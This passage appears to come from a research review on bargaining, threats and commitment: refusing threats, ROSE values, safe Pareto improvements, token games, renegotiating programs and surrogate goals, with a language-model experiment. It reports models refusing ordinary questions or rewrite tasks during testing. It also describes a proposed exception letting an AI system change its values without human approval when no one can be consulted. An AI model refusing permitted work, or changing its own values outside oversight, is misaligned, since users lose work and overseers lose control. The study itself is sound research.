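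A third problem is that A may not think she is making a threat. She may see Harm as a fair penalty for something B did earlier, and carry it out without expecting to gain. A reader of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) warns against ignoring "threats" such as a bank's promise to repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank would rather have the house than nothing, so it will follow through.

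Haggling causes similar trouble. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $10 for an item and a buyer would pay up to $20. If each treats the other's insistence on a price as a threat, they will never trade. Another problem is that threateners may punish someone for committing never to give in, to discourage others from doing the same. Baumann raises this objection in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* but doesn't consider it conclusive.

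B also can't ignore everything that fails to respond to him. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, even though the boulder won't change course. But if B gives way to boulders, threateners have a reason to behave like them, or to send someone who does. Companies sometimes do this by assigning complaints to staff who aren't authorized to give refunds. Samin replies that B should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that someone rolled at him to influence him. This seems right, but B then has to work out which kind he is facing.

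### Giving in only some of the time

In a work of fiction, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed a policy that sacrifices less, and Samin applies it to threats. The ultimatum game provides a simple example. One player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but gets nothing if the proposer offers $4. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the responder accepts $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. A proposer who tries to keep $6 then gets just under $5 on average, so they do better by offering $5. If they offer $4 anyway, the responder still gets it most of the time.

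One reader suggested accepting an offer with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but the responder rejects offers far more often than necessary. The responder accepts $4 40% of the time, compared with about 83% under Yudkowsky's policy, and $1 10% of the time, compared with about 55%.

For threats, let *f* be what A would get from a fair agreement, *d* what she demands, and *h* what she gets if she carries out the threat. If B accepts with probability *p*, A expects *pd* + (1 − *p*)*h*. This is no more than *f* as long as:

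*p* ≤ (*f* − *h*)/(*d* − *h*)

When A demands $7 and B gives in with probability *p*, A expects 7*p* + 1(1 − *p*) dollars, which equals $5 at *p* = 2/3. B then expects 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = $1, compared with $3 if he always gives in and −$3 if he never does.

| A demands | Highest safe chance of accepting | B's average payoff | B's payoff if he always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 80% | 2.60 | 4 |
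| $7 | 67% | 1 | 3 |
| $9 | 50% | −1 | 1 |
| $12 | 36% | −2.64 | −2 |

At these probabilities A is indifferent between threatening and splitting evenly, so B should accept slightly less often.

The policy works best against threats that would badly hurt the threatener if carried out. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, a fair coin toss is worth 2 to each, and a crash gives each driver −100. The threatened driver can swerve 97% of the time and still leave the other worse off on average than with the coin toss. A loses very little by harming B, so B has to refuse A much more often.

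### What B gets for the $2

B loses $2 on average by following this policy instead of giving in, but he faces fewer threats. If the policy leads a would-be threatener to offer an even split instead, B gets $5 rather than $3, so deterring one threat makes up for the expected loss from facing another.

Suppose a fraction *u* of the people B meets will threaten him whatever his policy, while the rest threaten him only if they gain by it and otherwise split evenly. Anyone who threatens him demands $7. If B always gives in, everyone threatens him and he gets $3. If he gives in two thirds of the time, he averages 5 − 4*u* dollars, which is more than $3 as long as *u* is below one half. If he never gives in, he averages 5 − 8*u* dollars, which is more than $3 only if *u* is below one quarter.

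Giving in some of the time is therefore better than never giving in if both policies deter the same people. It is worse than always giving in if B faces someone who will not respond to it and nobody else will learn what he did. It is also much less attractive when the harm is catastrophic. If Harm left B with −$100 instead of −$3, the policy would beat always giving in only if fewer than about 5.5% of the people he met were unresponsive.

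B also needs to know A's payoffs, both from Harm and from not threatening. If Harm secretly gave her $4 instead of $1, accepting two thirds of the time would let her average $6 by threatening him, so he should accept at most one third of the time. If Harm gave her $1 but her alternative to threatening were $2 from Keep/Keep instead of an even split, the limit would be one sixth. Samin advises refusing outright if B knows nothing about A's payoffs. If B knows a little, he can accept with a probability low enough that he is sure A doesn't gain by threatening.

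Giving A a second chance also undermines the policy. If she can repeat her demand after a refusal before deciding whether to harm B, and he draws lots again, he will accept one of the two demands in eight cases out of nine, and she will average about $6.33. Samin suggests rejecting all opening offers, explaining the policy, and drawing lots only over the final offer. But as a reader objected, people sometimes have good reasons to return with a better offer, perhaps because their alternative turned out worse than they expected. B loses some good agreements if he refuses to reopen talks and may be exploited if he agrees, and neither the reader nor Samin has a rule that avoids both problems.

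The lottery also has to be binding, because if the result is that B should refuse, he would rather pay A and keep $3 than suffer Harm. A program could run the lottery and sign or refuse on his behalf, but A would have to be able to check the odds beforehand.

### When the disagreement is honest

People who make unfair demands may sincerely think the demands are fair. Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), deals with this case without a lottery. A player may accept a deal they consider unfair, but only if the other side also gets less than in the deal the player considers fair.

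His example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times. Each player gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If you think 12 each is fair, you should refuse a deal that gives you 9 and the other player 14, because accepting would encourage such demands. But you can accept a deal that gives you 10 and the other player 11, which is worse for both of you than the fair deal and better than constant defection.

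The same idea can help when A and B insist on different selection rules. On the frontier from (0, 6) through (6, 4) to (10, 0), A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome of (6.25, 3.75) and B on the egalitarian outcome of (4.5, 4.5). In a variant that a reader proposed, each gets only what the other considers fair for them. A would get 4.5 and B 3.75, which is wasteful but much better than the 0 each gets when their demands clash. B also does better than he would by accepting A's demand at random, because he could accept it only 72% of the time if he wanted to keep her average at 4.5, and he would average 2.7.

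Other readers noticed that in this variant, A's claim about what B deserves reduces his payoff without affecting hers, so she loses nothing by understating what he deserves, or threatening to. In Yudkowsky's version, each step away from a player's idea of fairness lowers both players' payoffs. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised his idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

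### A rule that ignores some threats

B would have less need to refuse if A's ability to harm him didn't affect what they considered a fair division. Under the coco value it does affect the division, and A gets $7 because she can threaten Harm. In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor objects that this rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other.

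Diffractor traces the problem to the requirement that gaining an extra action never leave a player worse off. A rule that threats cannot influence therefore has to let some players end up worse off when they gain options. In Chicken, for example, a driver can end up worse off by becoming able to swerve.

Diffractor's proposed replacement is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In its hypothetical setup, a randomly chosen player goes first and picks an action. That player pays the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead of the selfish one. The most the first player can get this way is the surplus they can extract. The second player then proposes the most efficient outcome of the whole game, guarantees the first player that surplus, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is the average of the players' payoffs over both orders.

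If A goes first, her options are:

| A chooses | Highest total B's response can produce | Most B can get for himself | A can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Keep | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Harm | 1 | −3 | 4 |

Compared with Keep, Harm lowers B's maximum payoff by $5 but lowers the total by $6, so A does better by choosing Keep. B can also extract $5 when he goes first. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the amounts that A and B can extract and *s* is the largest total, A's ROSE value is ½*s* + ½(*e*₁ − *e*₂). Here *s* is $10 and both amounts are $5, so each player gets $5.

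Diffractor proves that this result holds generally for one kind of threat. Suppose every player gets buttons that destroy some of the other players' payoffs without lowering their own, regardless of what anyone else does. The ROSE values stay the same however powerful the buttons are, because pressing one lowers the total payoff and the target's best payoff by the same amount. The rule also gives all players at least what they can guarantee themselves.

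### Threats that still get through

Diffractor admits that conditional threats can still benefit the player who makes them. Suppose A gains a new action, keeping if B shares and harming him if he keeps. If B shares, A gets $7 and he gets nothing. If he keeps, he gets −$3. B therefore does best by sharing, so A can extract $7 instead of $5. Her ROSE value rises to $6 and his falls to $4.

This is still less than the $7 she gets under the coco value. It also doesn't depend on how badly she can hurt B. If Harm left him with −$100, her ROSE value would still be $6, because she gains only in proportion to what she could get by threatening him.

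The ROSE value protects B well against Harm as a simple action, but this protection disappears once players can use conditional commitments to extort payments. If A goes first, she can extract almost $13 by committing to harm B unless he signs a contract to pay her. If B goes first, he can extract almost $8 by committing to keep unless she signs his contract. Their ROSE values are then about $7.50 and $2.50, the same as if a fair lottery decided who could commit first. A harsher punishment also lets A demand a larger payment.

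The rule also may not select a single outcome when the players can't pay each other. On the frontier from (0, 6) through (6, 4) to (10, 0), three outcomes qualify: (5, 4⅓), (6, 4) and (7, 3). Diffractor suggests using the same rule to bargain again over which one to choose, so that each round guarantees both players more, but hasn't proved that this works. But the rule is less sensitive than the Nash rule to changes in the disagreement point. If a breakdown left B with −5 instead of 0, the Nash outcome would move from (6, 4) to (7.5, 2.5), while the three ROSE outcomes would stay the same.

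A reader of Diffractor's proposal objected that it would deny an honest baker a profit. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that he can give to Alice or throw away. He has no use for it, so under the ROSE value she has to pay him only a cent. The reply was that Bob could phone Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, she would agree to pay $1.01. If she has only a 50% chance of wanting bread, she could agree to pay $2.02 if she does.

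This covers Bob's costs but leaves him with only a cent of profit, however much Alice wants the bread. The rule treats throwing the loaf away as pointless destruction, like pressing one of the buttons, although many people would say a baker may refuse to sell. If the game instead requires both to agree to a sale, the ROSE value splits the gain equally. For an item worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer, the price is then $9, but only $5 if the seller simply chooses whether to hand it over.

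So someone still has to decide which refusals count as legitimate bargaining. Resisting all threats would also be undesirable. Another reader imagined a burglar who could steal someone's gold, and an owner who could make the theft less worthwhile by defending it. A rule that ignored the owner's threat to defend the gold would favour the burglar.

### Refusal as a rival commitment

B's refusal is itself a commitment, and it can clash with A's. Suppose each chooses a policy without seeing the other's:

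| | B refuses threats | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens and demands $7 | 1, −3 | 7, 3 |
| A proposes an even split | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

If A's choice is already fixed, B never gains by refusing. Refusing helps him only if his policy changes what she does, just as threatening helps her only if it makes him give in. So each wants to be the one whose policy doesn't depend on the other's. A clash costs A $4 compared with proposing an even split, and costs B $6 compared with giving in, so B has more reason to back down.

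DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that many people overlook this symmetry when they advise committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This policy works if nearly everyone follows it, or if the other player chooses the best response to it. But B refuses to adjust his policy to A's because he doesn't want to be exploited, and A may refuse to adjust hers for the same reason. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but sees no guarantee of this.

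The symmetry may break in B's favour if potential victims support each other's refusals. But threateners can build reputations too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that members of the mafia may gain respect by carrying out threats, though it suggests that in most cases threateners will lose more than they gain from such signalling.

### Whether updateless reasoning favours refusal

An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best at the outset, so if B is one, he may act the same way even if A commits first. If he initially believed that fewer than half of the people he met would threaten him regardless, he would adopt a policy of accepting two thirds of the time and stick to it after seeing A's commitment. Samin argues that other agents would foresee this, so threatening someone who reasons this way is never a good idea.

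In a discussion of the 2026 agenda, Samin suggested that intelligent agents would solve the problem in this way. The reply in defence of the agenda was that this shows only that A would regret threatening B once she knew his policy, and she might have committed when she expected a different one. If she initially thought he was more than two thirds likely to give in, threatening him was her best policy too, and they could clash just as two updateless players with incompatible demands can.

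In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can respond to anything it learns as its past self would have wanted. He adds that others can punish it for learning something only by making themselves worse off. Soto agrees that such an agent can learn freely, but replies that it still has to decide when its actions should depend on what it learns. If it responds to A's commitment, she may exploit it, and if it doesn't, they may clash. Which risk looks worse depends on its initial beliefs.

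Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would necessarily help. As a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating copies of itself. More capable players can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves.

Some philosophers reject the underlying theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues against a closely related account of rational choice by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. But B doesn't need an unusual decision theory to refuse a threat if he can bind himself before A chooses. An ordinary agent would commit to refusing if he expected A to see the commitment and respond to it.

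A court or platform could help by letting people register refusals before it accepts any other commitments, but it would have to limit what they could refuse. If B could register a refusal to accept less than $7.99, he could use the protection against threats to take nearly all the gains from cooperation. The platform could limit early refusals to demands backed by an act that fails the payoff test for threats, as Harm does. B could then refuse to pay A for not harming him, and A could still reject a bad offer from B.

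## Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Even if B registers his refusals early, A may not find out in time and may harm him anyway. Players can prepare for such failures by making them less destructive, without changing anyone's demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who, instead of going to war over a territory, could hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting it equals its chance of winning the war. Neither has to think this is a fair way to divide land, but they do have to agree on the odds. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems could simulate the war and honour the result.

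### Comparing games without predicting them

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how players play a game that leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have gone, and makes someone better off in at least one case. Players can therefore accept it even if they disagree about what would have happened. The coin toss in Chicken is not a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves a driver who would have won worse off.

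Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, introduced the idea for people who send representatives to play for them. By default, each person tells their representative to play the game as well as possible. They can instead jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the actions, and to value the outcomes differently from how they themselves do. To see whether this helps, they need to know how the play of one game relates to the play of another. Two assumptions provide the link:

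- If an action is worse for a player than some other action whatever the others do, removing it does not change how anyone plays. (Such an action is strictly dominated.)
- Players play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if relabelling the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant turns one game into the other.

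The second assumption applies once the players have removed all dominated actions. Neither assumption determines what anyone will do in a particular game. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) imagine a friend who decides which game Alice and Bob will play. To choose between Chicken and giving them $5 each, the friend has to guess how they would play Chicken. But if the alternative is a version of Chicken in which every payoff *x* becomes 2*x* + 4, and this raises every payoff, the friend can choose that version without guessing.

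### Chicken with Concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) analyze a version of Chicken in which driver 2 has a third action, conceding. If driver 2 concedes, driver 1 gets a payoff of 8 and driver 2 gets 0, whatever driver 1 does.

| | Driver 2: Dare | Driver 2: Swerve | Driver 2: Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Driver 1: Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Driver 2 always prefers swerving to conceding, because swerving gives driver 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 0 if driver 1 dares, and 3 instead of 0 if driver 1 swerves. Under the first assumption, the drivers therefore play as if Concede did not exist. This rules out the outcome with the highest total payoff, 8.

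A token game lets them use it. The moves in a token game mean nothing by themselves. For example, each driver might privately write "Dare" or "Swerve" on a slip of paper, and both then turn over their slips. Beforehand, the drivers commit to what they will do in the real game after each pair of slips:

| Slips (driver 1, driver 2) | Payoffs in Chicken | What the drivers do instead | New payoffs |
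|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | They draw lots, crashing with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerving | −2, −2 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the token game has the same structure as Chicken without Concede. By the second assumption, a driver who would have dared writes "Dare", and a driver who would have swerved writes "Swerve". Neither driver is worse off in any of the four cases.

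The drivers keep a 5/12 chance of a crash, even though they could agree not to crash, because a double dare has to stay bad for both of them if the game is to stay the same. If two "Dare" slips led to 4 each, writing "Dare" would be the better choice whatever the other driver wrote. Both would write it, and a driver who had expected to win 5 would get only 4. Among token games that treat both drivers alike, none gives each driver more than −2 for a double dare.

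### Promises that others can check

Under the 2022 approach, a player has to convince the other side that a representative values outcomes as instructed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this requires a clear view of how the representative makes decisions. Nobody can have a clear view of decisions made in the minds of people with a stake in the result. In a token game, the original players can play for themselves, and a court could enforce the commitment because anyone can check afterwards whether they did what the slips required.

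Their main example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can do so by announcement or by sending its navy. Claiming the whole seaway is always worse for a country than announcing a partial claim, so by default both make partial claims, and the game is another version of Chicken. But if both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1, which is a higher total than any pair of partial claims produces. The countries can use these two outcomes in lotteries:

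| Partial claims | Default payoffs | Lottery in the token game | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 20% both announce partial claims, 40% each for (8, −1) and (−1, 8) | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 | ⅔ chance of (8, −1), ⅓ chance of (−1, 8) | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | Half announcements, half war | −4, −4 |

Here each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but their formula gives −4.) This requires a source of random numbers that both countries trust, but no payments.

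The same paper studies two other promises that people can check afterwards. Players can promise not to use certain actions, as in disarmament, although deciding whether any such promise would be a safe improvement is computationally hard in general. They can also reveal what they would have done by default and agree to do something better. If all players can do this credibly, a safe improvement exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after they remove the dominated actions. Few people could prove what they would have done, but a program's open code might prove what it would have done.

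### Burning money, payments and bets

The 2026 paper extends token games by letting players also burn money, pay each other, or make contracts with outsiders.

Burning money can help because it keeps the structure of the game intact. Sometimes player 1 can get more only from an outcome that also gives player 2 more than the rescaling allows, and player 2 can then burn the excess. In a two-player game, a token game with burning can be a safe improvement in two cases. The first is when none of the outcomes left after removing dominated actions is efficient. The second is when exactly one of the remaining payoff pairs is efficient, that pair gives one player the most they can get in the remaining game, and that player could also get less.

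These conditions follow from how rescaling works. An efficient outcome must keep its payoffs, because raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. Each player's old payoffs map to new ones along a straight line, so if two different payoffs must stay fixed, all of that player's payoffs must. The same is true if one fixed payoff lies between the player's other payoffs, because tilting the line around it would raise payoffs on one side and lower them on the other. If a token game without burning offers no safe improvement, one with burning can therefore make only one of the two players better off.

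With payments, a safe improvement exists if no remaining outcome reaches the highest total payoff. One also exists if some player gets the same payoff in every remaining outcome that reaches this total, provided that this is the player's highest or lowest payoff and the player has at least one other. For example, if driver 1 in ordinary Chicken gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while driver 2 swerves, the highest total is 7, and only this outcome reaches it. A token game with payments can then change driver 1's payoffs to 0.8 times the old ones plus 1.2, so that driver 1 gets −6 instead of −9 when both dare. Driver 2's payoffs stay the same, including the −9.

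If daring alone pays 5 to either driver, every outcome except a crash pays a total of 6, and payments cannot help. But the drivers can sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both slips read "Dare" and nothing otherwise. After two "Dare" slips, they choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay out the 24, which leaves them with −9 each, as if they had crashed. Their incentives therefore stay the same, and they keep the price of the contract. If each dares one time in six, as in the equilibrium where both randomise, the contract is worth ⅔. Selling it for that price earns each driver ⅓ whatever happens and raises their expected total from 5⅓ to 6.

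The buyer must have no influence on the drivers, and the price must stay hidden until they have played. The drivers must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by committing to drive recklessly. If a buyer thinks every remaining outcome is possible and will pay something for a contract that might pay out, this method fails only when all remaining outcomes have the same total and no removed outcome has a higher total.

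To find out how often the other methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with three to nine actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both players can gain | Games where both can gain but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on one outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| Agree on one outcome and a payment | 10.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
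| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| Representatives with new values | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Representatives with new values, and payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 7.4% |

Token games with payments do far better than the other methods in the first column, but in 33% of all games they can benefit only one player. The other player gains nothing by signing and might demand a favour first. Both can gain in 13.3% of games, only slightly more than when representatives have new values and payments are possible. The figures also depend on which actions count as dominated. If players also drop actions that are worse than some lottery over their other actions, the share for token games with payments rises to 51.6%, and the share for plain token games rises from 9.0% to 13.5%. The games are randomly generated,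 unlike real negotiations, so the comparison between methods is probably more informative than the percentages.

### Programs that renegotiate

Players who submit programs can limit the damage without a token game. DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that contain a default program and a procedure for renegotiating. Such a program first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is inefficient, each program proposes a better outcome, and they carry out that outcome if the proposals match. Otherwise, they play their defaults.

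In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 gives the players 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0. Each player thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives way to an unconditional demand, so each submits a program that always chooses that player's preferred slot, and both get 0. If both programs could renegotiate a failed meeting to slot 3, each player would get 1.

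The two players may want to renegotiate to different outcomes, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes that can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. The set has to depend on the other program because, if a player added a modest outcome unconditionally, the rule might pick it even against an opponent who would have accepted something better for that player.

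Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least the lowest payoff they could each get in an efficient outcome. This payoff is 1 for each player in the scheduling example and also in ordinary Chicken, where it is much better than −9. A player can safely offer this much because the other player gets no more than they would by giving in completely, so the offer does not reward stubbornness.

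The guarantee helps A and B if a threat fails. If they can draw lots but cannot pay each other, each player's worst efficient outcome gives that player $0. After a refused threat, renegotiation would raise B's payoff from −$3 to at least $0, and A would still get at least her $1. The guarantee does not help when they insist on different fairness rules on the frontier from (0, 6) to (10, 0), because each player's lowest efficient payoff there is 0, the same as if they fail to agree. So this method protects players from destructive conflict but not from losing the gains from a deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players cannot always count on more than this guarantee, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

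A player has reason to renegotiate only if doing so doesn't provoke tougher bargaining. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a program that doesn't renegotiate treats a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default. They also assume that if A adds outcomes of this modest kind to her set, B won't remove others from his in response. Under these assumptions, renegotiating never lowers a player's expected payoff, and players who are otherwise indifferent will presumably choose it.

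The assumptions are plausible for players who can examine each other's programs in detail. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that players may fear exploitation if they respond to that much detail, and may check only whether the other side renegotiates at all. Someone who opts out could then bargain harder against everyone who has joined. The Center also criticises the published algorithm for offering its fallback to any program that renegotiates in sets, because such a program has little to lose by demanding more. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, though the Center has not yet confirmed it formally.

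### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that B gives his delegate but does not care about, so that people will threaten it instead of him. Unlike renegotiation, which requires both players to use special programs, a surrogate goal needs only one player to change, although the other has to respond to it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

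Suppose B's delegate dislikes seeing A burn $1 exactly as much as it dislikes Harm. A can then threaten to keep and burn a dollar instead of harming B, and the delegate is equally likely to give in to either threat. If the delegate refuses, A ends up with $1 either way, but B ends up with $2 under the burning threat instead of −$3 under the threat of harm.

If the delegate gives in to a demand for $7 two thirds of the time, as under the policy that makes threats unprofitable, A still averages $5. B's average rises from $1 to about $2.67, because he gets $3 two thirds of the time and $2 otherwise. He gains more when A demands more, because his delegate then refuses more often:

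| A demands | Chance that the delegate gives in | B's average if A threatens Harm | B's average if A threatens to burn $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 80% | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| $7 | 67% | 1 | 2.67 |
| $9 | 50% | −1 | 1.50 |
| $12 | 36% | −2.64 | 0.55 |

A has no reason to prefer burning money to Harm, since both threats pay her the same. B can give her a reason by having his delegate treat a slightly cheaper act, such as burning 90 cents, as equivalent to Harm. If the delegate still gave in 66.7% of the time, A would then average about $5.03 by demanding $7, so he would have to lower that rate to about 66.1% to keep threats unprofitable. B could also make his delegate less willing to give in to threats of Harm than to threats of burning. This would give A a stronger reason to choose burning, but B would lose more if she threatened Harm anyway.

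### A test on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario has a second version, in which the threatener would burn the same amount of its own money, and a third with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The aim was for a model with a surrogate goal to give in to the burning threat exactly as often as it gave in to the ordinary threat before acquiring the goal.

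They compared four methods:

1. A prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, teaches the model to answer burning threats as it answers ordinary ones.
3. Three separate prompts divide the work. The first detects a burning threat, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third asks for a response to the rewritten version.
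4. The same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the third and fourth methods, the responding model never sees that the original threat was to burn money. If it did, it might refuse more often, knowing that no real harm would follow.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless threats almost as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and measured the squared difference between the two rates of giving in. A squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points.

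Fine-tuning matched the two rates best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. This ranking held across the models tested. But only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and it refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether fine-tuning or the three-step method is better.

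The methods differed more clearly in their side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to see whether the models would start protecting banknotes for their own sake. With the three-step method, the models' behaviour changed by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. With the simple prompt, it changed by a little over 5 points, or by more than 10 if the models had to answer without reasoning first. With fine-tuning, it changed by about 9 points.

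The three-step method and fine-tuning barely affected how the models responded to ordinary threats, or their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt changed responses to ordinary threats considerably. It also made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not drop, but it became much more likely to refuse to say whether it agreed with statements about its goals and character. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from a stronger model.

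All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the poor results from simple prompting may be out of date. The advantage of hiding the surrogate threat from the model that responds seems more likely to last, because a more capable model would be at least as quick to detect that burning money harms nobody.

The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or not. A real delegate might answer a threat of negative advertisements with a positive campaign of its own, but the equivalent response to a burning threat is unclear.

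Small errors can matter to a threatener. If B's delegate gave in to burning threats three percentage points less often than to threats of Harm, A would lose 18 cents on average by threatening to burn instead. To make up for this, burning would have to cost her about 50 cents less than harming him.

### When surrogate goals could fail

A also has to believe that the delegate cares about the burning, and B has an incentive to deceive her about this. If she demands $9 and threatens to burn a dollar, B gets $1 if his delegate gives in and $2 if it refuses, so he would like it to refuse every time. A will expect this, so if she cannot inspect the delegate, she may as well threaten Harm. A short program that she can read might convince her, but a person's assurance probably wouldn't.

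Threats may also become more common, because some people who would never harm B might be willing to burn a dollar of their own. If everyone who threatens B demands $7 and everyone else splits evenly, each threat costs him $4 on average without the surrogate goal and about $2.33 with it. He is still better off with the goal unless it makes threats over 70% more frequent. That margin seems fairly comfortable when the threatened harm is large, but it shrinks when the harm is small.

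B might also demand more or refuse more often if he knows that failure will harm him less, and A would then have no reason to cooperate with the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might reassure her. Under participation independence, B demands the same whether or not she takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, he demands what he would have demanded if he had known in advance that she would not take part. If B demands 60% whether or not A takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had he known in advance that she would not, he meets the first condition but fails the second. The Center hasn't settled whether the second is necessary.

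If A ignores the surrogate goal and threatens Harm, B is no worse off than before, as long as his delegate still responds to Harm in the old way. She might ignore the goal because she doesn't understand it, or because she wants to hurt him. If B has made his delegate tougher against real threats, he loses more when she ignores the goal.

Another problem is that the players still have to divide what they save. In the example with a demand for $7, B gets the whole $1.67 and A gets nothing. She could insist on threatening Harm until he offers her a share, and they would then be bargaining over the improvement. The random games suggest that this problem is common when payments are possible. It is less serious than the original bargaining problem, because both players can fall back on the game as it was, but it could still prevent them from improving anything.

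The two assumptions behind safe improvements can also fail. The second is that rescaling a player's payoffs leaves their behaviour unchanged. This is reasonable for someone who follows the Nash rule, which does not depend on units. A player who believes in equal payoffs might behave differently in the version of Chicken where only driver 1's payoffs change, since driver 1 now suffers less from a crash than driver 2. People may also take a game on slips of paper less seriously than a real one.

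The first assumption is more of a problem for A and B. Under it, they would ignore Harm, which is a dominated action because A always does better by keeping. Ignoring Harm is right if A cannot commit, but if she can, Harm determines how much B has to give up, and removing it would change the bargaining completely. To apply the theory to threats, the players have to treat the commitments themselves as the actions, as happens when a surrogate goal replaces one threat with another.

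Even when both assumptions hold, they guarantee only that the new arrangement is better than the default. B does better with a delegate that has a surrogate goal than with the same delegate without one, but might do better still with a delegate that never gives in. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Oesterheld with pointing out this gap. Renegotiation is meant to close it by allowing any program as the default, but this requires the assumptions about beliefs described above.

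Timing matters for the same reason. If B commits to his demands before adopting a surrogate goal, A may suspect that he chose them knowing that failure would hurt him little. If the delegate already has the goal when it sets the demands, it has something to lose if bargaining fails. The Center therefore worries that AI systems or their developers will make commitments too early and accidentally rule out these methods. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misbehaviour. The system could then never adopt a surrogate goal in a conflict that left no humans to ask. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone, and plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would have the same effect.

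## Testing commitments on people and on AI agents

Theories of commitment mostly assume that players calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. People often don't behave this way, especially when someone tries to extort them, and AI agents may differ from the theory in other ways. Experiments can show which predictions hold, although most experiments use simple games in which both players are in the same position.

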